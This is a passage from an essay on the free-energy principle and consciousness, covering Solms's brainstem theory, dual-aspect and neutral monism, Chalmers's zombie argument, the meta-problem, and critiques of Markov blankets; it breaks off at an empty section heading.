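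Solms and Friston exclude such devices because, they argue, non-living systems are "spared the obligation of minimizing their free energy". This conflicts with the broadest version of the principle, which applies to stones as well as animals. Solms later proposed a more useful condition, which restricts feeling to systems that must question their surroundings because their existence depends on the answers. The phone has no such need. But this condition comes from biology, and adding it does not change the equation for w.

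### The evidence from patients and animals

Most neuroscientists have looked for consciousness in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Solms thinks studying vision misled them, and he argues from clinical evidence that the source of consciousness is the brainstem.

Some of Solms's evidence concerns children with hydranencephaly, who are born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral hemispheres. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five such children and their families in 2004. Solms reports that Merker saw the children smile, laugh, fuss and cry in ways that suited the situation. They preferred familiar people and toys, and some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise. Some also had absence seizures, brief lapses in which a child stops responding, and their parents could tell when the child was "back". Solms takes this as strong evidence that the children were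 conscious between seizures.

Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still groom, play, swim and mate, and the females can raise pups. The surgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper removed large areas of cortex from patients under local anaesthetic without interrupting the patients' reported consciousness, according to Closer To Truth's *Solms’s Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*. The same page describes Patient B, who lost the insula on both sides to a brain infection. Over 27 years of study, he reported and showed the full range of bodily feelings, although some researchers hold that this part of the cortex generates them.

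Solms cites a finding that destroying two cubic millimetres of the reticular activating system, the brainstem network that keeps the brain awake, reliably abolishes consciousness. Electrically stimulating this part of the brain can cause intense feelings, including a sudden suicidal depression that ends when the current stops. Brain scans of people feeling fear, sadness, anger or joy show strong activity in the upper brainstem and reduced activity in the cortex. Many drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis act on chemicals that brainstem cells produce.

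This is good evidence that feeling depends on the brainstem, but weaker evidence that the brainstem produces feeling by itself. Turning off the power at the mains darkens a house, but the mains switch does not produce the light. The neuroscientist Christof Koch similarly calls the brainstem nuclei "enablers" of consciousness that do not provide its content. Solms replies that the children and the rats show feelings without a cortex, which a mere enabler could not produce.

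The reply depends on inferring feelings from behaviour. Patients who say that stimulation makes them miserable have a cortex, as did Penfield's patients and Patient B, apart from the areas they had lost. The children and the rats cannot speak, so no case combines a spoken report of feeling with the absence of the whole cortex. Many children with hydranencephaly also keep some cortex, so the rats provide a cleaner test, but their behaviour is harder to interpret. Solms answers that nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, and that it would be arbitrary to demand more evidence from these children than from anyone else. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out a theory such as Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown's, in which circuits below the cortex can produce emotional behaviour but the feeling itself requires the cortex.

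In the blog post *Mark Solms’ theory of consciousness* (2021), SelfAwarePatterns regrets that Solms did not engage with the broader literature in his book, and points readers to a review by the neuroscientist Anil Seth. SelfAwarePatterns also rejects the common idea that the brainstem is the oldest part of the brain. The forebrain arose very early in vertebrate evolution, and even fish have a forerunner of the cortex. So basic feelings could be ancient and still arise in the forebrain.

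Where feeling arises in the brain matters less to dual-aspect monism than Solms's presentation suggests. If feeling turned out to need the cortex, he could still say that feeling and cortical activity were two appearances of one process. And if it arises in the brainstem, as he argues, a physicalist can still say that feeling is brainstem activity.

### Solms's answer to the hard problem

Chalmers asks why seeing does not go on "in the dark", without experience. Solms agrees that explaining how vision works does not answer this, because people can perceive and learn without being aware of it. But he thinks feeling is different, because nobody has a feeling without feeling it. If so, an explanation of what feeling does for an organism should also explain why there is something it is like to feel. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review of the field, similarly reconstructs his position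 as granting that the functions of vision and memory leave out experience, but denying that every function does.

He bases the explanation on features of living systems. A Markov blanket gives a system a point of view, because the system can register the world only through its own boundary and no other system can sense its internal states as internal. Changes are good for the system if they help it survive and bad if they threaten its survival. Because the system must keep its several needs distinct, each need has its own quality.

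None of these steps clearly establishes that a system has experiences. The right-hand bead also registers the world only through its boundary, and Solms himself says that having a point of view does not make a system sentient. Categories do not have to feel like anything either. In statistics, a "qualitative" variable is one with distinct categories instead of amounts. An alarm panel can have separate signals for smoke, flooding and burglary, and can rank them by urgency, but probably nobody would say that smoke feels different to the panel from flooding.

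The argument from unfelt feelings has a similar gap. An unfelt feeling is impossible by definition, but that doesn't show that the mechanism Solms describes, with its error signals and changing precision, could not operate without being felt. A referee of Solms and Friston's paper objected that their account is a form of functionalism, one of the hard problem's main targets. Solms and Friston replied in a footnote that being felt is less external to the function of feeling than to the function of vision. That seems true of feeling as people ordinarily understand it, but it may not be true of the function in the equations.

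Solms and Friston concede that something without feeling could conceivably do the same job, just as an animal can move without legs. They think biology should explain the mechanism that evolved, even if others were possible.

### Why Friston, Wiese and Hobson reject this reading

Friston and colleagues note that Markovian monism resembles dual-aspect monism, but they decline to call it a dual-aspect theory.

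Part of their reason is that the position is unstable. If the two aspects are two kinds of property, the view is a form of the property dualism they have already rejected. If reality is fundamentally both mental and physical, the view comes very close to neutral monism. Solms's writings show how easily dual-aspect monism moves towards neutral monism. He says that the function underlying memory is "in itself" both psychological and physiological, but also that the language for such functions should be neither psychological nor physiological. Friston and colleagues list these two options, "both" and "neither", as the most popular versions of neutral monism.

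Dual-aspect monism is a separate position only if its two aspects are irreducible to each other. Friston and colleagues doubt that the two information geometries meet this test. Whether they do depends on what "reducible" means. Friston and colleagues use it for a necessary link between the two, which dual-aspect monists already expect. If such a link were enough for reduction, even Spinoza's example of a circle and the idea of that circle would fail the test.

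If reduction instead means calculating one geometry from the other, the altered rows of beads show that neither geometry can be reduced to the other. Both depend on the whole row, much as Solms's two appearances depend on one basis. But the row is entirely physical, so a physicalist can accept this too.

The test also provides little evidence about feeling. Both geometries measure distances between probability distributions, and an outside observer with the right data could calculate either. Solms's inner aspect is what it is like to be hungry or afraid. Whether or not one geometry reduces to the other, the result would not show whether the feeling of hunger is reducible.

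Friston and colleagues also object that a dual-aspect theory requires realism about encoded beliefs. An aspect of reality can't be just a useful way of speaking, so the theory would have to treat the belief description as literally true of every system with a Markov blanket. This counts against anyone who identifies the mental aspect with the extrinsic geometry. Solms partly avoids the objection, because his mental aspect is feeling, and he thinks that many systems with Markov blankets have none. But he then has to explain, just as a physicalist does, why the same kind of process has an inner appearance in some systems and not in others. He answers that feeling emerges gradually as organisms face more needs and less predictable surroundings, but a physicalist could give the same answer.

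The remaining objection is that the theory would give single-celled organisms minds. Solms and Friston had partly accepted this implication. They call the basic mechanism "proto-mental" and write that the subjective states of protozoa "must entail affect", in their sense of the word, though they don't claim that protozoa feel as people do. Friston and colleagues instead treat the implication as a reason to look for another interpretation.

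The objection relies on the conviction that single cells have no minds, which some researchers don't share. Friston and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese whose title begins "Where There is Life There is Mind". The objection also depends on what counts as a mind. If having a mind only requires responding in ways that serve survival, a bacterium may well have one, and most physicalists could agree.

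### Can Friston hold both views?

The two papers agree on more than the names of their positions suggest. Both offer a physical theory and use the same equations. In their conclusion, Friston and colleagues call the importance of precision "exactly the endpoint" of Solms's analysis of consciousness. They connect precision with the extrinsic geometry, in which the distance between two beliefs depends on how precise the beliefs are.

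Friston and colleagues say that physical properties explain computational and mental ones. Solms says instead that physiological events are appearances, just as feelings are, and that what underlies them must be "something non-physiological". The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because something can be non-physiological and still physical. Solms later writes that the mechanism of consciousness reduces to "physical laws", and gives the minimisation of free energy as his example.

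One way to reconcile them is to treat the two aspects as two ways of knowing the same event. A neuroscientist knows an event in a patient's brain through a pattern on a screen, and the patient knows it by feeling afraid. An identity theorist would agree that the pattern on the screen does not produce the fear. The underlying event would then be what the identity theorist calls brain activity, and what Solms calls the function would describe what that activity does. This reading also fits Solms's claim that consciousness has causal powers, because the felt event is the one that moves the body. It is close to the identity that Friston accepted in his interview with Sobrado.

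This solution makes it hard for Solms to distinguish dual-aspect monism from physicalism. If the aspects are only ways of knowing, a physicalist can accept everything he says, including that people know their own brains from the inside. To keep a distinct position, he would have to say that the underlying event is as much mental as physical, or neither. Nothing in the equations supports that addition, and his own appeal to physical laws favors physicalism.

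Solms must also clear up a confusion about free energy before he can treat the underlying process as one thing. In his summary, he describes free energy as energy that a system is not putting to effective work, then says that one calculates it from the difference between predicted and actual sensations. The first description sounds like thermodynamics, while the second concerns variational free energy. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, as they do when a hungry animal eats. Solms could keep only the variational quantity, but that measures how well the system predicts, and he would still have to say what the system is made of.

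### Neutral monism and panprotopsychism

Neutral monists can argue more simply from the mathematics that, because a system can be described in two ways and neither has priority, the system itself is neither mental nor physical. Friston and colleagues see a great advantage in this view because it removes the question of how two kinds of thing could interact. Mental properties might still have no effects of their own, however.

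They decline neutral monism for two of the reasons they give against dual-aspect monism, that it would commit them to realism about beliefs and to minds in single cells. The objection about realism is stronger. A neutral monist who gives the two descriptions of the beads equal standing needs a reason to think that the belief description captures anything beyond the springs. Neutral monists could reply that they never meant to identify the mental with Bayesian beliefs, but they would then lose the support of the free-energy principle, since its second description concerns only such beliefs.

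Friston and colleagues treat panpsychism as a kind of property dualism, because it makes mental properties fundamental and non-physical. If mentality is already present in everything, Markov blankets can't help explain where minds come from. Panprotopsychism fits their framework better, because the property of encoding a belief could be the non-conscious ingredient that this view requires.

They also decline this view, for two reasons. The first is that the special ingredients of panprotopsychism are supposed to be non-structural, meaning they go beyond how things are arranged and related. But encoding a belief seems to be a relation, since the right-hand bead would stop encoding one if someone took the left-hand bead away. The second reason is again realism, since an ingredient of consciousness would have to be really present in the system.

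A panprotopsychist could answer that the belief description captures the structure and that some unknown quality underlies it. But this quality would not appear in the equations. It could equally well underlie the physical description, so the free-energy principle would give it no special support.

### Pebbles

Every reading that treats the belief description as literally true has to account for stones, because the formalism can be applied to them too. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, show how it applies to a pebble. Molecules on the pebble's surface can count as sensory states, the molecules next to them as active states and the rest as internal states. Pressure and heat from outside affect the surface, and the pebble gives heat back. If the pebble has a Markov blanket and lasts, one can describe it as minimising free energy and so as inferring the state of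 the river around it.

Van Es and Kirchhoff raise this as a problem for biology, because a principle that applies equally to pebbles and plants seems unable to explain what is special about living things. They take no position on whether anything literally performs inference. The problem becomes one about minds only if someone adds that the belief description is a mental aspect of whatever it describes. Dual-aspect and neutral monists who rely on the extrinsic geometry do add this, so on their view pebbles would have at least the beginnings of a mind.

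One suggested difference is that a pebble's internal states change very little, so the distance they cover in the intrinsic geometry is short. Van Es and Kirchhoff reply that this is a difference of degree. A shingle beach contains many pebbles, each responding differently to waves and weather, and the internal states of a large enough beach could be as varied as those of a bacterium.

They prefer a test of autonomy, which they take from enactivism. A system is autonomous if its processes keep one another going and each would stop without the others. In a cell, metabolism builds the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and the food that enters keeps metabolism running. The processes that shape a pebble form no such loop, because the river carries the pebble and other stones wear it down, but this wear does not keep the river flowing.

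The test separates cells from pebbles, and a physicalist can easily adopt it. It is less helpful to a monist who wants every physical process to have a mental aspect, because it gives pebbles none. It also classes single cells as living, so anyone who uses it to decide which things have minds will have to say that single cells do, which Friston and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the lack of an objective line between the living and the inanimate. *A free energy reconstruction of arguments for panpsychism* uses it to rebuild an old argument. If mind goes with life, and life shades gradually into non-life, there seems to be no point at which mind could first appear. The weakness of this argument is that mind could still be completely absent at one end of a gradual change, just as noon is not night to any degree even though day turns into night gradually.

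Kiefer remarks that his own thesis comes close to panpsychism, which shows that physicalist arguments can also lead toward that view. His thesis is still more selective than a theory that attributes a mind to everything with a Markov blanket. On his thesis, a pebble would have a mind only if its parts fluctuated with the same probabilities as the things they represented, and there is no general reason to expect that.

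### Starting from awareness

Idealists, who hold that reality is fundamentally mental, have also used the free-energy principle. *The Awareness-First Theory* argues that Markovian monism does not explain why there is any awareness, since it relates two descriptions of a system without showing why either should come with experience. The paper starts from awareness instead. Its basic principle is that awareness stays coherent as its contents change, and it treats physical law and free-energy minimisation as partial expressions of this coherence. Physical objects are then structured appearances within awareness. The theory predicts that experience can stay unified when inference about the outside world breaks down, as in dreams. Friston and colleagues would agree that their mathematics does not by itself produce experience. But the proposed alternative is not yet a derivation, because the paper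 writes its principle as δA = 0 and leaves an explicit mathematical definition of A, the field of awareness, to future work. The argument for starting from awareness is also open to doubt. It relies on the fact that all scientific observation takes place in someone's awareness, but this concerns how people learn about physical objects, and it does not follow that those objects exist only as appearances.

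## Does it explain why there is experience at all?

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a person molecule for molecule but has no experience. It winces and complains when it stubs its toe, but feels nothing. Few philosophers who discuss zombies think any exist. They ask whether zombies could exist, because if they could, a complete physical description of a person would leave out the person's experience.

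Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives the argument in three steps:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction, even on careful reflection.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible, though perhaps only in a universe very different from ours.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.

Chalmers says, borrowing an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke, that if zombies are possible, God still had work to do after creating all the physical processes in the world.

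### What a zombie would share with a person

Everything in the free-energy formalism follows from a system's states, its flow and its random fluctuations. A zombie would share all of these with the person it duplicates, so it would also have the same steady-state probabilities, generative model and beliefs. If the person's free energy fell by 1 nat when they recognised a friend, the zombie's would too.

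The zombie's surroundings must be duplicated too. The extrinsic geometry describes beliefs about what lies outside, so it could differ between the person and a zombie in a different environment. Chalmers also describes a zombie world, a whole universe physically identical to ours but without consciousness. In that world, the intrinsic and extrinsic geometries would both be the same as in ours.

The zombie argument applies to every physicalist theory, so it does not reveal a special fault in the free-energy principle. But it undermines the hope that the belief description supplies what the physical description lacks. Friston and colleagues say that both geometries depend on the same Langevin dynamics. Anyone who can conceive of those dynamics without experience can therefore conceive of the beliefs without it.

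Chalmers also considers "inverts", physical duplicates who have different experiences, such as seeing green where the original sees red. The row of beads shows why a geometry alone could not exclude them. The right-hand bead's belief travels 2.83 units whether the bead moves from 0 to 2 or from 0 to −2, so swapping left and right leaves the distances unchanged. Similarly, even if the distances between beliefs matched the similarities between colour experiences, they might not determine which experience goes with which belief. Human colour experience may be too asymmetric for such a swap, but that would exclude only inverts, not zombies.

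### Structure and dynamics

Physicalists can reply that zombies seem conceivable only because we know too little. Thomas Nagel has suggested that we may be like the earliest Greek philosophers, who could not have understood how matter could be energy. With better concepts, we might see that a zombie is as impossible as a square circle.

Chalmers thinks no future physics could help in this way. Physical theories describe structure and dynamics, that is, how things are arranged, what states they can be in and how those states change. From such descriptions one can deduce only more structure and dynamics, even when the results are surprising, as when chemistry emerges from physics. Truths about what experience is like are not truths about structure and dynamics, so nobody could deduce them from physics.

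The free-energy principle is clearly a theory about structure and dynamics. The Langevin equation describes how states change, the Markov blanket is a pattern of independence, and the two geometries consist of distances. The principle also uses the word "belief", but Chalmers warns that words like this have both a functional and a phenomenal sense. A system represents a cup in the functional sense if it responds to the cup appropriately, and in the phenomenal sense if it has an experience as of a cup. Physics can explain functional representation, but that doesn't explain experience. Bayesian beliefs, which even the right-hand bead has, are at most functional representations.

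Philosophers dispute how to state the argument. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers object that Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, yet defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences. Some structural truths would then trivially imply truths about experience. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small change to the premise avoids this. Even if the objection succeeds, it would not help anyone deduce an experience from a Langevin equation with no term for experience.

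Another reply to the argument is that experience has a structure too. Friston and colleagues compare their framework with integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. This theory starts from five supposed properties of every experience: it exists for itself, has parts, is specific, is unified and has definite limits. Friston and colleagues find a counterpart for each in the mathematics of belief. For example, the counterpart of unity is that each point in the space of average internal states encodes a single belief, however many external states that belief covers.

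The comparison is informal and too easy to satisfy, since the right-hand bead also encodes one specific belief and no other when it is at 1. Friston and colleagues speculate that further constraints on generative models might separate conscious systems from the rest. Chalmers would say that even a perfect match leaves the explanatory gap open, because experiences differ in what they are like, and one can conceive of the same formal pattern without those differences.

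### Conceivable but impossible?

Many physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They often compare experience with water. People could once coherently suppose that water was not H₂O, but since water is H₂O, there could not have been water without H₂O. Experience might be brain activity in the same way, as Friston is inclined to think.

Chalmers replies that the two identities differ. Someone with a complete physical description of the world could work out that H₂O is the liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain, and is therefore water, but no comparable reasoning leads from neurons to experience. The identity between experience and brain processes would have to be a principle that nothing else explains, and in science such principles are normally laws connecting different things.

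He also argues that people who think they are imagining water without H₂O are misdescribing a possible world in which some other liquid looks and behaves like water. This explanation doesn't work for consciousness, because anything that feels conscious is conscious.

Some physicalists answer that the difference lies in our concepts. We recognise a pain by having it, not by working out what plays a certain role, so no description of the brain will ever seem to guarantee pain, even if pain is a brain process. Chalmers thinks this does not explain how the concept of pain and the concept of a brain process could refer to one thing. The free-energy principle doesn't settle the matter. It may help to specify which brain activity an experience is identical to, but the identity does not follow from its equations.

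### Is consciousness like a heap of sand?

Friston and colleagues question what people are imagining when they imagine a zombie, an exact duplicate of a conscious being that lacks consciousness. Because generative models differ in depth only by degree, they conclude that consciousness is a vague concept with borderline cases. People who think they are imagining a zombie may instead be imagining a system that differs slightly from a conscious one.

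They compare consciousness with a heap of sand. Three grains are not a heap, and adding one grain to something that isn't a heap never seems to make it one, yet enough grains in the right arrangement are a heap. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that a heap must be more than grains of sand. In the same way, the right structure as a whole is enough for consciousness, although adding a little structure to a clearly unconscious system may never make it conscious.

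The heap analogy is a good answer to anyone who argues that structure cannot be sufficient because no single addition makes the difference. The zombie argument does not rely on such additions, however, because it starts with a complete physical duplicate. Nobody can coherently suppose that a grain-for-grain copy of a heap is not a heap. Chalmers makes the same point about water and genes, since we cannot conceive of a physical duplicate of our world that lacks them. The heap therefore illustrates how consciousness seems to differ from other things made of parts.

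Vagueness also does little to explain clear cases. Someone with a severe toothache is clearly conscious, and the question is why that person's brain activity hurts. A gradual difference in models doesn't guarantee a vague boundary between conscious and unconscious systems either. Water warms gradually but starts to boil at a fairly definite temperature, and consciousness could similarly begin at a fairly definite point as models gradually become deeper.

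They are surely right that nobody can picture a complete duplicate of a brain, with its billions of neurons, but Chalmers's argument does not require anyone to. A mathematician can reason about a shape with a million sides without visualising it, and Chalmers asks only whether the description "physically identical but not conscious" contains a contradiction. To answer him, a physicalist would have to find a contradiction or show that a description without one can still be impossible.

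Friston and colleagues use vagueness to help explain why zombies seem possible to so many people. This is a different problem from why there is experience at all, which they don't claim that vagueness fully solves.

### Why do people think there is a hard problem?

Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls this broader task the meta-problem, which is to explain why we think consciousness poses a hard problem. People say that they can't see how experience could be physical, that someone could know all about the brain without knowing what red looks like, and that a physical duplicate of a person might lack experience. These statements are behaviour, and they express judgements that brains produce. Chalmers classes the meta-problem as an easy problem, in his technical sense, because finding the mechanism that produces these judgements would solve it.

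*Bayesing Qualia* (Clark, Friston and Wilkinson, 2019) proposes such a mechanism. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a pain. The paper treats them as something the brain infers, not as the raw data from which inference begins.

The proposal relies on the brain's hierarchy of inferences. Suppose someone wakes in an unfamiliar room and sees a pinkish wall. The lowest levels register signals from the eyes, which change with every eye movement. A middle level summarises them as a patch of pink. A higher level infers the cause, which may be a pink wall in white light or a white wall in the pink light of dawn. The person might give these explanations probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent, but be 99 per cent sure of the pink patch.

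According to Clark and colleagues, evolution and the demands of action can lead a brain to treat such middle-level inferences as especially certain. A sophisticated agent can also recognise that these inferences don't establish what the world is like. It can doubt the colour of the wall without doubting the pinkness, so the pinkness seems to be something other than a property of the wall. The agent then represents the pinkness as special and irreducible, and is puzzled about how it could fit into the physical world.

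The pinkness may also seem impossible to put into words. If the higher levels receive only the result of the middle-level inference, not the steps behind it, the person can say that pink differs from green but not what makes it pink. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made a similar proposal in 2019. In an abstract on PhilArchive, he attributes the apparent presence of directly revealed, non-physical properties to how the brain processes sensory information.

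Clark and colleagues give a plausible account of why people distinguish appearances from the outside world, but the hard problem concerns a gap between appearances and the brain. Certainty alone doesn't make people puzzled about that gap, since they are certain of their own names without wondering how a brain could know a name. Most of the explanation must therefore come from the claim that agents represent some inferences as irreducible. To test this claim, researchers would need to find out whether the puzzlement depends on representing inferences this way.

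There is little direct evidence so far. Chalmers knew of no experiments on whether ordinary people find zombies conceivable. He cites a 2010 study by Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery in which people were much more willing to say that a robot can see red than that it can feel pain. If all confident sensory inferences seemed equally special, one might expect more similar answers. But Chalmers points out that "see" can mean just detecting a colour, while "pain" more readily suggests a feeling. The participants may have been answering two different kinds of question.

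### Illusionism

Illusionists think that solving the meta-problem would dispose of the hard problem. On their view, introspection misleads people into believing that their experiences have special, non-physical qualities. If brain mechanisms alone can explain this belief, there is no longer a reason to think that the qualities exist.

A zombie's middle-level states would be exactly as certain as a person's, so it would also conclude that it had ineffable experiences, and it might write about them. The mechanism that Clark and colleagues describe would explain the zombie's writing and a person's equally well. An illusionist concludes that people are in the zombie's position and that nothing is missing from either.

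Chalmers takes illusionism seriously and has said that he would be an illusionist if he were a materialist. But he thinks consciousness is real and that explaining our judgements about it is not enough. In the 2003 paper, he grants that such an explanation might remove the evidence for experience that comes from watching other people, since all we observe is what they do and say. It doesn't remove the reason each person has from their own case, because someone in pain doesn't believe in the pain just to explain their own complaints.

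Illusionists must explain why their view is so hard to accept. In an abstract on PhilArchive, the philosopher Derk Pereboom suggests that this is because people can't easily imagine how they would check whether introspection is accurate, and because an illusion of experience would itself appear to be an experience.

In their conclusion, Clark and colleagues describe their account as "realist in that it identifies qualia with distinctive mid-level sensory states". On this reading, qualia exist, but people are wrong about their nature if they take them to be raw and irreducible. The account is easy to mistake for illusionism. On an online philosophy forum, Isaac took the paper to explain only why people might think they have qualia, while Michael disagreed and quoted the description above.

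Chalmers proposed in 1990 that a theory of consciousness should explain what people say about consciousness in a way that fits its explanation of consciousness itself. Clark and colleagues' realism does well by this standard, because it identifies qualia with the same middle-level states that produce people's reports of them.

Identifying qualia with middle-level states also makes zombies contradictory, since a physical duplicate would have the same states. Chalmers would reply that this only changes the meaning of "qualia". The zombie has the states that Clark and colleagues call qualia, but one can still ask whether it feels anything. Explaining why people ask this question doesn't by itself show that the question is mistaken.

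Friston and colleagues also describe qualia and puzzlement about them as Bayesian beliefs. Puzzlement is a belief about one's own beliefs, which requires a layered generative model. Layers require some states to be independent of others, so Friston and colleagues conclude that a system that faces a hard problem must have Markov blankets within Markov blankets.

A row of five beads has this structure. The second bead is a blanket between the first and the last three, and among those three, the fourth is a blanket between the third and the fifth. When the fifth bead is at 1, it encodes the belief that the third is at about 1.5. When the third is at 1.5, it encodes the belief that the first is at about 1. In the mathematical sense, the fifth bead has a belief about a belief. Friston and colleagues offer nested blankets only as a necessary condition, so the beads are not a counterexample, but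 having this structure clearly falls far short of being puzzled.

### Which models go with experience?

In the June 2026 interview, Friston and Sobrado discussed whether the mathematics could show why there is subjective experience. Friston said he was "not sure that one would be able to demonstrate" this. He thought one could instead reduce the hard problem to asking what kind of generative model a system must have for us to infer that it has subjective experience.

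Friston's answer has three parts. The system must model the consequences of its own actions so that it can choose between them. Its model must also include the hypothesis that it is the one acting, which Friston, following Dennett, calls an illusion "so to speak". This normally requires a model with deep layers that can represent the system as acting in a particular context and state of mind. Finally, the system must distinguish itself from others like it, because otherwise the question of who did what would not arise.

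The last condition can be written as an ordinary Bayesian inference. Suppose two people push at a cup and it slides. The first person initially thinks they are equally likely to have moved it. The cup's path had a probability of 0.9 if the first person moved it and 0.3 if the second did. The first person should then assign "I did that" a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A robot arm working beside another could do the same calculation, and we could not tell from the arithmetic whether the robot would experience being the one who acted.

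Friston goes further and says that without others there would be no need for subjective experience. This is plausible for a sense of oneself as one person among many, but much less plausible for pain. A newborn baby can presumably feel pain before it knows which events it causes, and an animal that never met another of its kind could still feel pain. Friston defines the experience he means as belonging to a subject who owns it, so his conditions may concern self-awareness more than feeling. Solms, who starts from feeling, requires much less self-knowledge.

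Self-modelling may not be enough even for the richer kind of experience. In *From Physics to Sentience*, Sheikhbahaee, Safron and colleagues (2024) comment on the path-based version of the principle and its "strange" particles, which can be described as inferring their own actions. They object that Friston's group never makes clear how "sentience" relates to consciousness, and warn that "not all self-referential systems are necessarily sentient or conscious". They think conscious experience probably requires a complex network that supports an integrated model of the world. They advise researchers to start with systems known to have experiences and then ask which others share the relevant properties. This would improve the evidence about which systems are conscious but, like the search for computational correlates, it assumes that some are.

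Sobrado suggests that evolution could explain why there is experience. He considers the objection that natural selection could have produced zombies, creatures that do everything we do but without experience. He replies that selection works on random variation and happened to favour creatures with experience. But selection can favour one creature over another only if they differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and a person and a zombie would not. If experience is identical to the brain activity that guides behaviour, as Friston thinks, then selecting the activity also selected the experience. Evolution would then explain why creatures with such brains exist, but the identity would have to be established in some other way.

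## Can a mathematical model settle what the mind is?

The zombie argument challenges every physical theory of consciousness. Other critics object more narrowly to drawing conclusions about what minds are from the equations of the free-energy principle. They hold that a Markov blanket is part of a scientist's description of a system, and that a description can be accurate without revealing whether the system is physical, mental or neither.

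### What a model shares with its target

Majid Beni, a philosopher at Middle East Technical University, raises this objection to Markovian monism in *A critical analysis of Markovian monism*. He accepts that philosophers can defend theories about what scientific models are. A model might be a material thing, like a miniature ship in a test tank, a fiction, like a frictionless plane, or a mathematical structure. Beni argues that none of these theories supports either neutral monism or reductive physicalism, because they are about models rather than the things models represent.

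The precision matrix for the row of beads is a table of numbers, so it is neither physical nor mental. In suitable units, the same table could describe how wheat prices vary in three towns along a road, if each town trades only with its neighbours. It doesn't follow that beads or prices are made of some neutral stuff, and it is the same mistake to infer that reality is neutral because the formalism is. A physicalist would make a similar mistake by arguing that minds must be physical because the Langevin equation comes from physics.

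Some properties of a model carry over to its target. When James Watson and Francis Crick built a model of DNA from metal plates and rods in 1953, they claimed that DNA had the model's shape, but not that it contained the metal. They had separate evidence for the shape, including X-ray images. Similarly, researchers could find evidence that a brain has the pattern of independence that defines a Markov blanket. Being neither mental nor physical is more like being made of metal. The equations have this property because they are abstract, and nobody has proposed a measurement that would show whether a brain shares it. Beni's argument is therefore compatible with Markov blankets being real, but it removes one reason for drawing metaphysical conclusions from them.

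### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) argues that writers on the free-energy principle use the term "Markov blanket" for two different things. It calls one a "Pearl blanket", after Judea Pearl, and the other a "Friston blanket".

A Pearl blanket belongs to a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it), its children (those it points to) and its children's other parents. Anyone who knows the values of these variables can ignore the rest of the network when estimating that variable. Bruineberg and colleagues give an example with 18 hidden variables and two observed ones. A statistician estimating one hidden variable needs to consider only the six variables in its blanket, instead of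 averaging over the other 17 hidden variables. Nobody who uses the blanket to simplify a calculation in this way takes it for a physical surface.

A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues trace its appearance in part to Friston's *Life as we know it* (2013), which simulates a "primordial soup" of particles that affect each other over short distances. Friston built a network from the record of which particles influenced which others electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected nodes as internal states, and their parents, children and children's other parents as the blanket. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the internal ones, rather like a cell membrane.

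Bruineberg and colleagues don't find this shell surprising, since the particles act on each other only at short range. They point out that Friston left the mechanical forces between particles out of the network, although the simulation included them. He also chose how many internal states to look for and assumed that the soup had settled by the time the simulation stopped. With other choices, he might have found a different boundary in the same soup.

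A Markov blanket can also include things both inside and outside the body. In the knee-jerk reflex, motor neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can set them off. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer is part of the patient's blanket. The definition has to include the hammer because, once we know the neurons fired, whether it struck is evidence about the command. If it didn't strike, the brain probably sent one.

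Treating the spinal neurons as the internal state doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who moves the patient's leg by kicking it would then be part of the blanket, because the kick also causes the leg to move. The spinal neurons would also count as inferring the doctor's intentions from the hammer, which Bruineberg and colleagues think would make them "a highly unusual kind of agent".

Getting from a Pearl blanket to the boundary of an agent therefore requires several more premises: that the chosen variables are the right ones, that the internal states belong to an agent, that what the agent does counts as inference about its surroundings, and that the structure in the model also exists in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues present a dilemma. Without these premises, the blanket is a sound statistical tool that settles no philosophical question. Any philosophical conclusion reached by adding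 them depends mostly on the premises themselves, and the success of the statistical tool does not support them.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" also describes this contrast as one between two research programmes. In "inference with a model", a neuroscientist uses a network to estimate what a brain is doing, or the brain uses one to estimate what is in front of the eyes. In "inference within a model", one part of the network or simulated primordial soup is the agent and infers the state of another part. Only the second programme could establish what an agent is. But its results concern an idealised mathematical structure, so they apply to real agents only if the world has that structure.

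Bruineberg and colleagues also argue that the location of a blanket depends partly on the modeller's data and choice of variables. For example, a brain scan that combines signals from many neurons cannot show a single one firing. They take this as a reason to treat blankets as modelling tools, but it doesn't show that blankets exist only in models. Suppose a sensor measures the middle bead's position with a random error that varies as much as the position does. Given the sensor's readings, the positions of the two end beads still have a correlation of one fifth, so the data contain no blanket even though the row of beads does. Choosing variables doesn't make the result subjective either, just as choosing which hilltops to survey doesn't make the distance between them subjective.

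The choice of variables does undermine the idea of a single privileged boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper, co-written by Maxwell Ramstead, which describes biological systems as carving out "their own boundaries" but later refers to "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens". If a blanket can go around a cell, a person or a whole species, we can't use the presence of a blanket to determine which of these has a mind.

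### Is the duality assumed from the start?

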